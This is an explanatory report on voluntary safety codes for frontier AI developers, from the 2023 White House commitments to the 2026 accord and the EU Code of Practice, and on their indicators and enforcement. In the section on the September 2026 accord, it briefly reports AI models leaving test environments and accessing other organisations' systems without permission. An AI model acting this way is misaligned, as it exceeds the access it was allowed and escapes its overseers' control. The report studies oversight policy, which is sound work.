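# Voluntary codes of conduct for frontier AI developers: shared commitments and measurable targets

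## What is a voluntary code for frontier AI developers, and what is it made of?

A voluntary code for frontier AI developers is a published set of safety promises that companies make without being legally required to. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The first such code to draw wide attention dates from July 2023, when seven American companies agreed to it at the White House. Several more have followed, most of them hosted by governments. The promises tend to cover the same few matters, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and telling the public about their limits.

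Some codes define frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models, so the models they cover change as the technology improves. Sixteen companies accepted one such code at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The code, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company's models can therefore stop being covered if they don't keep up with competitors' models. The EU tied its code to a legal category instead. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models fall under the "systemic risk" rules of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

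In EU consumer law, *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules that no law or regulation imposes, and that sets out how the traders who undertake to follow it will behave. A code therefore needs companies that have undertaken to follow it. The companies at Seoul did, which makes them signatories. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, which came out of a meeting that King Charles III convened in Scotland, are a doubtful case. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but no signatories. People will probably go on grouping the principles with the codes, though it is hard to point to a company that has promised anything.

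### The four layers

A code can have up to four layers. The first is the commitment, a promise that usually has the same wording for every signatory. The second is measures, the specific actions that the code lists as the way to fulfil the commitment. The third is indicators, which are things one can count or rate to show how far a company has fulfilled the commitment. An indicator that the code itself names is a key performance indicator, or KPI. The fourth is targets, the values that indicators must reach, often by a date. Most codes stop at the first or second layer. The EU code's drafters planned to include KPIs but later dropped them.

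Protecting model weights from theft is a good example. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A thief could also remove its safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The wordings below are invented for illustration, and the figures are arbitrary.

| Layer | Invented wording | What an outsider could check |
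|---|---|---|
| Commitment, written as a principle | The company will protect its model weights from theft. | That the company made the promise. Short of a theft that becomes public, almost nothing could show a breach. |
| Measure, written as a required process | Before each release, an outside security firm will try to steal the weights, and the company will repair the weaknesses it finds. | Whether the company hired a firm, when the test took place and whether a repair list exists, provided the company shows its records. |
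| Indicator | Each quarter the company will publish how many people can copy the full weights, and how many of the outside firm's attempts succeeded. | The figures and their trend, but not whether any figure is good enough. |
| Target with a date | By 31 December 2027 no more than 25 people will be able to copy the weights, and the outside firm will have failed in four attempts running. | A yes or a no on a known day, if an auditor can confirm the count. |

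Existing codes fall in the top half of this table. The Seoul companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for weights they have not released. Taken literally, that promise only commits a company to spending something. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) is one layer further down the table. It calls on developers to store weights in a secure environment with limited access, run a process for managing vulnerabilities, review their security regularly and set up a programme for detecting insider threats. An outsider could ask for evidence of each, but the environment need only be "appropriately secure", and the code doesn't specify how often "regularly" is.

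The lower layers are easier to check, but a target is still inexact if companies can count its indicator in different ways. Two honest companies could disagree about whether the people who can copy the weights include the cloud provider's administrators, and so publish figures that look comparable but aren't. The break-in test has a similar weakness, since a company that hires a mediocre firm to run it will pass more often.

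The number of actual thefts is no better an indicator than these, even though theft is what people care about. A competent thief leaves no trace, and thefts should be rare even where security is poor. A company with a one-in-ten chance of losing its weights each year would still have a clean record in nine years out of ten. Official incident reports add little information. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), these include unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, where death, injury or catastrophic harm results. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone would fall outside this category. The limit was deliberate, and an analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly lists amendments that narrowed some incident categories to events that actually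 cause harm.

### Processes, outcomes and thresholds

A process commitment is a promise to carry out a procedure, whatever the result. The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026 consists almost entirely of process commitments. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), it calls for internal controls, a dedicated team to manage them, an external auditor to verify that they work and a board committee to oversee the team. A company that appointed an auditor would have kept that promise even if the auditor found that the controls had failed.

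An outcome target specifies a result, such as no thefts in a year or fewer than one harmful answer in ten thousand dangerous requests. The company can choose how to meet the target, but if it misses, it has broken the commitment even if it was diligent. Process commitments can also include numbers, as in "an outside security test every six months". The break-in target in the table falls somewhere between the two, because it measures how the defences perform in a trial that stands in for a real theft.

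A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that, once reached, requires the developer to apply stated safeguards. Reaching it doesn't mean the developer has failed. For instance, a developer might decide that once a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, the model's weights must move to a system that far fewer employees can access. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers often run a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Someone must then choose the pass mark, the score that separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one.

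The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds of this kind and explain them in a published document. Companies have given this document various names, but this report calls it a frontier safety policy. According to AGORA's copy of the text, the thresholds can take into account estimates of risk, existing safeguards and the setting in which people use the model, as well as its capabilities. However the companies define the thresholds, they must meet the condition that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold.

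Seoul is therefore a code with common commitments and individual thresholds, and indicators can also be common or individual. Every signatory reports a common indicator using the same definition, so readers can compare the companies. Among recent texts, the closest to this is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in November 2026. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format so that the findings can be compared.

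A common indicator may fit some companies badly. For example, several developers release the weights of some models for anyone to download, and counting the people who can copy those weights is meaningless after release. Individual indicators avoid this problem because each company picks one that suits its business. But a company can also pick an indicator that makes it look good, and can change it later. A compromise is for every company to report the same indicator but set its own target for it. Readers can then compare how ambitious the targets are as well as the results.

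### What "voluntary" can mean

Signing is optional in all of these codes. What happens to a company that signs and then breaks its word varies a great deal.

Some voluntary codes have no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no means of enforcement. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it to reporters as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump said the companies would enforce it by "policing each other".

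That is an appeal to reputation, which can have some force, but only if someone can notice a breach. The Seoul companies promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to explain publicly if their approach changed. Anyone can check whether a framework has been published, but it takes an expert to judge whether it is weak, and if a company skips a test that its framework describes, probably nobody outside will know. The G7 governments seem to have recognized this problem, since they agreed in the Hiroshima code to develop proposals for monitoring tools with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also issues principles on AI.

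A signatory can also become liable for what it says in public about its promises. Under Article 6 of the European Union's 2005 directive, a trader that breaks a commitment in a code misleads consumers if the commitment was firm and verifiable, not merely "aspirational", and if the trader has advertised that it is bound by the code. The breach must also bear on a consumer's decision, such as whether to buy. In the model-weights example, the dated target in the last row looks firm and verifiable, but the principle in the first row would probably be too vague to count, which gives a cautious company lawyer good reason to prefer the principle.

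California has gone further, with a law written for frontier developers in particular. Under Senate Bill 53, as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) summarises it, large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and put it into practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points to a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework, and the Assembly's analysis mentions an exemption for statements that were reasonable and in good faith. The penalty runs up to $1 million per violation. It applies, according to a third firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), even where a company has lied to nobody and has simply failed to follow its own framework. So a company that began by writing a frontier safety policy of its own free will may find, once that policy doubles as its California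 framework, that the state can fine it for departing from the text. (Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was under discussion, and for companies of this size either sum is small.)

The EU code is voluntary in another sense. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's duties bind them either way. The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must use other means to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

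A code can move from one of these senses to another. The Hiroshima code was meant to serve while governments worked out more lasting rules. The White House accord includes the possibility that its steps could in time become law, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In Paris, the signatories voluntarily committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, and those standards may be mandatory.

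The table lists the main codes by date. The press calls the September 2026 accord both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The count of ten Dumfries House principles comes from *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

| Code | Date | Convener | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government under President Biden | List of company promises |
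| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments | Voluntary guidance in eleven actions, open to endorsement |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Eight numbered commitments under three outcomes, with signatories |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | Three chapters, with signatories; recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act |
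| White House accord | September 2026 | US government under President Trump | Joint statement of four voluntary steps, with signatories |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | Governments and companies meeting in Paris | Joint declaration that both governments and companies signed |
| Dumfries House Principles | December 2026 | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation | Ten principles, with contributors but no announced signatories |

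## What have developers promised in common, and how exact are the promises?

The shared codes since 2023 overlap in wording as well as in subject. The 2023 White House commitments, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments all contain the phrase "insider threat safeguards", but none includes a standard for judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

The table puts a fairly exact promise from each of four texts beside a vague one. None of the four texts includes a penalty.

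| Text | Fairly exact promise | Vague promise | Date for fulfilment | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" | None | Nobody named |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" | "Prioritize the development of advanced AI systems to address the world's greatest challenges" | None | Nobody at first; since 2025 companies can answer an OECD questionnaire |
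| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" | The next AI summit, held in February 2025 | The company, with outsiders where it sees fit |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Have an independent outsider assess whether the company's controls work | "robust internal controls" | None until December 2026 | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board |

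### From Washington to Seoul

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House in July 2023. They said they would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They would share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images. They would also publish reports on their models, prioritise research on harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

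The promise to publish reports was the most exact of the eight. Each report was to include the safety evaluations the company had run, the model's significant limitations, its effects on social risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Anyone can check whether a report exists and covers these subjects. But the promise applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, it did not require a report from a company whose new model was slightly less powerful than a competitor's. It was also limited to "significant" releases, and each company decided which of its releases qualified.

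The seven companies also promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and within a week four of them announced one, the Frontier Model Forum. That promise was easy to keep and to verify. Their promise to prioritise research on societal risks is much harder to verify, because any company with a research budget can say it does this. The companies set no dates for any of these promises, which they meant to last until regulation on substantially the same matters came into force.

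The G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code in October 2023 as guidance for any organisation that develops advanced AI. Unlike the White House commitments, it had no signatories at first. Its eleven actions include most of the White House list and a few more, among them published risk management policies, work on technical standards, and protection for personal data and intellectual property. The code is also more specific about the dangers developers should look for, which include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

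On public reports, the Hiroshima code is broader than the earlier White House text because it doesn't exempt models behind the frontier. It is also softer, because it turns the White House list of what a report should include into examples of what one might include. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" appear throughout the code, and the developer decides what is appropriate.

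The monitoring tool that the G7 had asked the OECD to help with came out in February 2025. Usually called the Hiroshima reporting framework, it is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk evaluation, information security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and the OECD put their answers online. This is the closest any of the global codes has come to a common indicator, since every company answers the same questions. But most of the answers are prose, which is hard to rank, and a company can describe how it tests for dangerous abilities without giving a single result. The OECD doesn't grade the answers, so the framework does little to establish whether they are true, though it probably makes it easier to find out what a company claims to do.

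The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had a wider membership than either earlier text. The sixteen companies included Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and the large American developers. The companies reaffirmed all eight White House promises almost word for word, in a list of current best practices. They added a promise to publish, by a set date, a frontier safety policy with thresholds that each company sets for itself.

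That date was the first in any of the shared codes, and it applied to a document. The promises about what happens afterwards are looser. In AGORA's copy, companies are to look for further mitigations "as needed" to keep risks below the thresholds, and to give the work "sufficient resources". Keeping risk below a threshold would be an outcome target if somebody other than the company chose the threshold and measured the risk. The commitment on outside scrutiny is weaker still, because companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, and a company could do that by saying that none of them take part.

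### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much shorter than the earlier codes and covers a different subject. It has one page of text and one of signatures, which Trump posted on Truth Social. "Super intelligence" in its title means artificial intelligence, not a stronger future kind. Trump signed an order the same day replacing the older term with the new one in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord's other name, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes it better.

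Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for his AI company xAI, which SpaceX bought in early 2026. Sources list this sixth company under either name. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI, while The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX. The White House also listed SpaceX among the companies at a follow-up meeting in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul, are not among the six.

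The fullest account of the contents comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks are all within scope.
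2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes the problems that come to light.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This arrangement is roughly how large banks and listed companies supervise their accounts, but a financial auditor has accounting standards to judge the books against. The signatories have only agreed to meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices for AI safety, which is close to what seven companies promised in 2023. Until those standards exist, an auditor can probably report whether a company's controls do what the company intended, but has no agreed basis for reporting that the company aimed too low.

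The accord's strictest commitment is that companies should "ensure models do not hack or access technical systems" (quoted in Duball) in ways nobody intended. This is a promise about a result, so a single incident would seem to break it. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. Had the accord existed at the start of the year, half of its signatories would have struggled to claim they had kept it. A company's lawyers could reply that "ensure" only describes the purpose of the controls. No body exists to interpret the text, so neither reading is authoritative.

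The published accounts of the accord also don't define "independent", which describes both the auditor and the board committee. The company will pick and pay the auditor. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board. American stock exchanges have rules on which directors count as independent, but these mainly concern a director's financial and family ties to the company and were not written with AI safety in mind.

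The accord also lacks the public reporting that the three earlier texts had. As Mascellino describes the four layers, the people who run the controls send reports up to the board, and nothing has to be made public, so a company could follow the accord fully while outsiders learned nothing about its models.

### What "morally binding" adds

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", a phrase that made most of the headlines, including that of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The phrase has no legal meaning. At most, it means that the companies have put their reputations at stake in front of a president who could make life difficult for them in other ways.

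Trump told reporters that he left the policing to the companies because the models are so complex that it is very hard to bring in somebody from outside to examine them. That is a fair point about government inspectors who lack training and access, but it fits badly with the accord he had just signed, whose third layer depends on an outsider being able to examine the models.

Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord "a start", though they may not have meant the same thing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, stressed to journalists that it was only a start. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, treated the matter as more or less finished and credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility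 for safety. The text is consistent with both views, because it allows for later laws but commits the signatories whether or not those laws pass.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The White House posted the resulting deadlines on one of its X accounts that evening. The first two columns of the table follow the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

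| Due | What each company has agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether an existing safety team counts, and what powers it needs |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must end, what it covers and who sees the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far away the last date on the timeline can be |
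| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to convene an independent committee of the board, which would check compliance | Whether the meeting has to happen |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask six companies whether they have a team, an auditor and a roadmap, and each answer will be yes or no. The only earlier shared promise that could be checked this way is the Seoul deadline for publishing a frontier safety policy. The roadmap also fills part of the gap left in September, because a company has to announce it publicly.

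What the dates leave open is mostly the part that matters for safety. Suppose a company signs a contract with an auditor on 30 December. It has then met the deadline, even if the auditor begins work in the spring, looks at one product and reports in confidence to the board. As Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. (Several of the signatories already worked with outside evaluators of some kind, so for them the December deadline may require little more than a new contract.)

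The roadmap deadline is in effect a deadline for setting other deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the internal controls themselves as due by the end of January, but in the list that Stan took from the White House statement, only minimum standards for the controls are due then. Each company sets its own timeline for introducing the controls, so it can avoid missing its deadline by choosing a late one.

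The timing is also a little odd, because the standards and the board's review of compliance share the same date. A committee that meets in the last week of January could be reviewing compliance with standards a few days old, and would be unlikely to have any audit findings. The first meeting will probably be about plans. A second meeting, six months or a year later, could be about results, but it has no date.

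The wording for the board committee is also weaker than the rest. The companies will form, hire and announce by the end of December, but they only "aim" to hold the committee's meeting in January, so a company whose committee doesn't meet until March could still have kept its promise.

Reporters disagree about whether these deadlines are binding. LaCasse calls them binding, while Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the deadlines "official" and the accord "nonbinding". Semafor and Stan seem to be right, since LaCasse also notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

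### Does it matter that there is no penalty?

As soon as the companies signed, critics' main complaint was that there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. The News International reported safety advocates' view that a moral obligation isn't enforceable. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR, in comments quoted by Duball, that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race between developers would reduce the harm to the public. The race, he said, pushes companies into unsafe decisions that harm other people, and a promise without a penalty doesn't change those incentives.

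The accord's defenders don't dispute that it is unenforceable, but they see it as a way to get something done now. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented it as an example of the administration working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress had offered no alternative at that point. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete, and he called consensus "elusive". Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step, and a move towards a standard for self-regulation, but he concedes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

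The signatories' own argument is about trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that companies earn it through safety, and that developers were "moving together as one". His second remark implies what is probably the best argument for a joint promise. A company that pays for auditors and delays releases to fix problems loses ground to competitors that don't, but not if they all do the same at the same time. This answers part of Pascal's complaint about the race, but it only works if each company believes that the others are really keeping the promise. Competitors have little reason to believe that when an auditor's scope and findings are secret. The argument also doesn't extend to developers that haven't signed, including every Chinese one.

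The critics are right about the text, but their complaint applies equally to the 2023 promises, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments. Since December, the accord has differed from these because some breaches would be visible on a particular day. A company without an auditor on 1 January would face awkward questions from the press and from the White House, which announced the date. This puts some pressure on companies to hire an auditor, but hardly any to hire a demanding one.

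The accord has no penalty, but existing law might supply one, at least in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a public promise that a company never meant to keep could count as deception. However, Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the commission. State law may offer stronger enforcement, since measures like outside audits and internal controls also appear in state and federal bills.

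### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles came out in the same week as the American deadlines, but they state values. Developers are to take "a human-centred approach", build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and make sure humans always remain in control. LaCasse also mentions prudence, fairness, human dignity and protection of the environment. King Charles said society should benefit from the technology while "humanity, as part of nature, remains sacred".

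Read literally, a promise that humans will always remain in control is more demanding than anything in the White House accord, because it has no exceptions and no "as appropriate". It sets a target for outcomes but has no indicator. Nobody has said how to measure control, or whether a model that leaves a test environment for an hour and is then shut down has escaped it. Companies can accept such absolute language with little risk because no one could show that they had fallen short.

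It is also unclear who has accepted the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation, which drafted the text, lists contributors. LaCasse adds that nobody yet knows how binding the principles are. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did endorse their substance, and he warned against building fully autonomous systems to which people might cede control.

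Values can still be useful where a more exact text has a gap. Neither the White House accord nor the December dates require a company to publish its auditor's findings. A developer that took "transparent by design" seriously would publish them anyway, or at least explain why it withheld them. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have put their names to both texts in some form, so it would be reasonable to ask each which it intends to do.

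## Why did the EU code plan performance indicators and then drop them?

The EU code was meant to include key performance indicators (KPIs). One draft listed about 65, but the drafters removed all of them less than three months later. The reason they gave most often was that companies could satisfy the indicators without making their models safer. This was true of many of the indicators, though not all, and pressures the drafters didn't mention probably mattered too.

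### What the AI Act asks for

Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice, mentions key performance indicators (KPIs) but does not require them in every code. It assigns responsibility for the codes to the AI Board and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two bodies "shall aim to ensure" that codes state their objectives and "contain commitments or measures, including key performance indicators as appropriate". A code can therefore lawfully omit KPIs if there is a case that they are not appropriate.

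Under paragraph 5 of the article, signatories should report regularly on what they have done and what resulted, again measured against KPIs "as appropriate". The next sentence, which has no such qualifier, requires that KPIs and reporting duties "shall reflect differences in size and capacity" between participants, so a code can't hold Google and a firm of thirty people to the same figures.

The drafters followed this rule by using the same indicator for every company and lowering the target for small ones, often to zero. For example, larger companies were to share guidance on testing with ten other organisations, while small companies did not have to share it with any. But a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. The third draft's glossary counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover under €50 million or a balance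 sheet under €43 million. A start-up with 200 employees, €2 billion from investors and hardly any sales would qualify, even if it had built one of the most capable models in the world.

### Three drafts in four months

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, November 2024) announced a hierarchy of measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), but left the KPIs for later because time was short. The chairs named the EU's code on disinformation, which has its own indicators, as one of the draft's influences.

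The first draft also sketched how the layers would work together. If tests showed that a model had capability X, the company would need safeguards Y in place, "guided by Z KPIs". For example, X might be the ability to help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, and Y might be training the model to refuse requests for such help. An obvious choice for Z would be the share of these requests that the model still answers.

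In December 2024 the same group published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which renamed the layers "commitments", "measures" and "key performance indicators" (KPIs). It kept the pattern, though the safeguards were now "tracked by Z KPIs". This draft had actual KPIs, about 16 on copyright and nearly 50 on models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models. The chairs described them as preliminary and asked for comments.

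The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March and had no KPIs. The chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version and wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

A principle in all three drafts partly explains this. Measures should be hard to circumvent, which the drafters hoped to achieve by "avoiding unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A proxy is something measured in place of something harder to measure, such as hours spent on testing in place of the quality of the tests. The second draft listed dozens of proxies, even though it stated this principle in its opening pages.

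### What the indicators would have counted

About half of the indicators for models with systemic risk had a numerical target. The rest were descriptions that a company would either match or not. The table lists seven of the indicators. The last column is a judgement about how a company could have met each one, and does not come from the drafters.

| Indicator in the second draft | Target | How to meet it without lowering risk |
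|---|---|---|
| Share of the code's commitments on systemic risk (numbers 6 to 21) for which the company's frontier safety policy details procedures | 100% | Write a few paragraphs on each, however weak the procedures |
| Share of tests relevant to the highest risk tier that the company repeats every six months | 100% | Retire the slow, expensive tests and repeat the cheap ones |
| Average number of kinds of evidence, for the highest risk tier, that don't depend on access to the model | 2 | Add a literature review and a market survey that nobody uses |
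| Share of research hours that go to exploratory safety research | 10%, or 0% for small companies and those that only release open-source models | Relabel existing research |
| Share of "defined" access points to unreleased model weights that have the specified security controls | 100% | Leave an awkward access point off the list |
| The frontier safety policy is comparable in rigour, breadth and depth to those of similar companies | None (qualitative) | Match a competitor whose policy is weak |
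| The company has a documented whistleblower policy that lets staff report wrongdoing without fear | None (qualitative) | Adopt a good policy that staff don't trust |

Percentage targets are especially easy to manipulate because a company can change the denominator. One KPI in the second draft required 80% of the tests for the highest risk tier to be state of the art. A company that ran ten tests for that tier, seven of them state of the art, would miss the target at 70%. If it dropped two of the older tests that didn't qualify, it would pass with seven out of eight, or 87.5%, but the AI Office would know less about the model.

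The KPI on elicitation had the same weakness. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or better instructions. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless in a test. The drafters probably worried that companies would put their best engineers on products and leave the testers short of help. For the highest risk tiers, they therefore wanted the engineering hours spent on elicitation to reach 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. If that project took 40,000 hours, the company would need to spend 30,000 hours on elicitation, but it could cut this to 15,000 by splitting the project into two equal halves on paper. A company that used AI agents for elicitation might fail the KPI however good its tests were, because agents don't log engineering hours.

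A few indicators could have penalised careful companies. One set a target for half of a company's licensees (the businesses that build on its model) to report "actionable evidence" about the highest risk tiers. If a model was so safe that its licensees had nothing to report, its developer would have missed the target.

None of the KPIs measured harm or risk. The second draft had no KPI for its commitment on safety safeguards, for the decision to stop developing a dangerous model, or for reporting serious incidents. In their note on safety safeguards, the chairs wrote that "an outcome-based approach is likely most effective", but they named no outcome to measure. Nearly all the numerical KPIs attached a figure to a process commitment. The code had no outcome targets even before the drafters deleted the KPIs.

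### The reasons the chairs gave

In notes to the third draft, the chairs explain what changed and why. In six of them, all on the commitment to analyse risk, they say they removed KPIs because these were vulnerable to "specification gaming". In AI research, this term describes a system that does what its designers rewarded instead of what they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each piece of rubbish it collects might tip over the bin to collect more. In the note on sharing tools and good practice, the chairs add that the KPIs "might have created perverse incentives", presumably because a target of three new tools encourages a company to split one useful tool into three.

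They rejected the KPI on engineering hours for different reasons. It seemed inappropriate for the size and structure of many developers, and they thought it "would not be sufficient either", since a company could use the hours badly.

The chairs' third reason for changing the commitment on who is responsible for risk inside a company was that some readers had taken the KPIs to be compulsory, which the chairs said they had never intended. The second draft made this an easy mistake. It calls most of its KPIs "potential", but not those on copyright. It lists targets of 100%, which look compulsory. It also proposes attaching several KPIs to each measure on a severe risk, "thereby requiring" companies to act.

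In the copyright section, the chairs moved parts of some KPIs into the measures. For example, one KPI had called for a single document setting out the company's copyright policy, and in the third draft the chairs made that document part of the measure.

The third draft also records complaints that had little to do with gaming. Companies objected to paperwork, especially to checking every six months whether they had followed their own policies, and the chairs removed that check. To avoid creating unnecessary work, the chairs also stopped requiring companies to repeat their tests every six months. The notes usually attribute requests only to broad groups such as "providers" or "stakeholders", so it isn't possible to trace the removal of the KPIs to a particular company or campaign group.

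### Why gaming isn't the whole explanation

The gaming argument is convincing for the indicators it was applied to, but the chairs also deleted others that would have been hard to game. One set a 30-day deadline for giving outside testers access to a released model after a formal request. Another set a five-day deadline for publishing a company's report on a model after its release in the EU. A company either meets such a deadline or doesn't, and it can't improve the result by dropping tests or relabelling staff.

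Even an indicator that companies can game has some value. Most companies that sign a code presumably don't intend to cheat, and "reproduce half of your most important tests" is clearer advice than "be rigorous" for an engineer who wants to do the job properly. The drafters could also have kept the indicators and dropped the targets. A company would then have published its elicitation hours without having to reach a pass mark, so it would have had much less reason to manipulate them.

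Lack of time probably played a part, though this is an inference. The AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, and the chairs wrote in December that they had not had enough time for detailed proposals. The text also looks rushed. One KPI on the security of model weights appears again under a measure about what companies should publish, though it doesn't assess publication. Another is a percentage with no target. Fixing some 65 indicators in a few months would have been a great deal of work, especially since the field's tests were immature.

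The code's legal role probably mattered too. Signatories rely on the code to comply with the AI Act, so missing an 80% target could have been used as evidence against them, and the drafters needed companies to sign. The drafters seem to have dropped particular KPIs because companies could game them, but the decision to have none at all seems to have come more from wanting a simpler text that companies would accept.

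### What replaced the indicators

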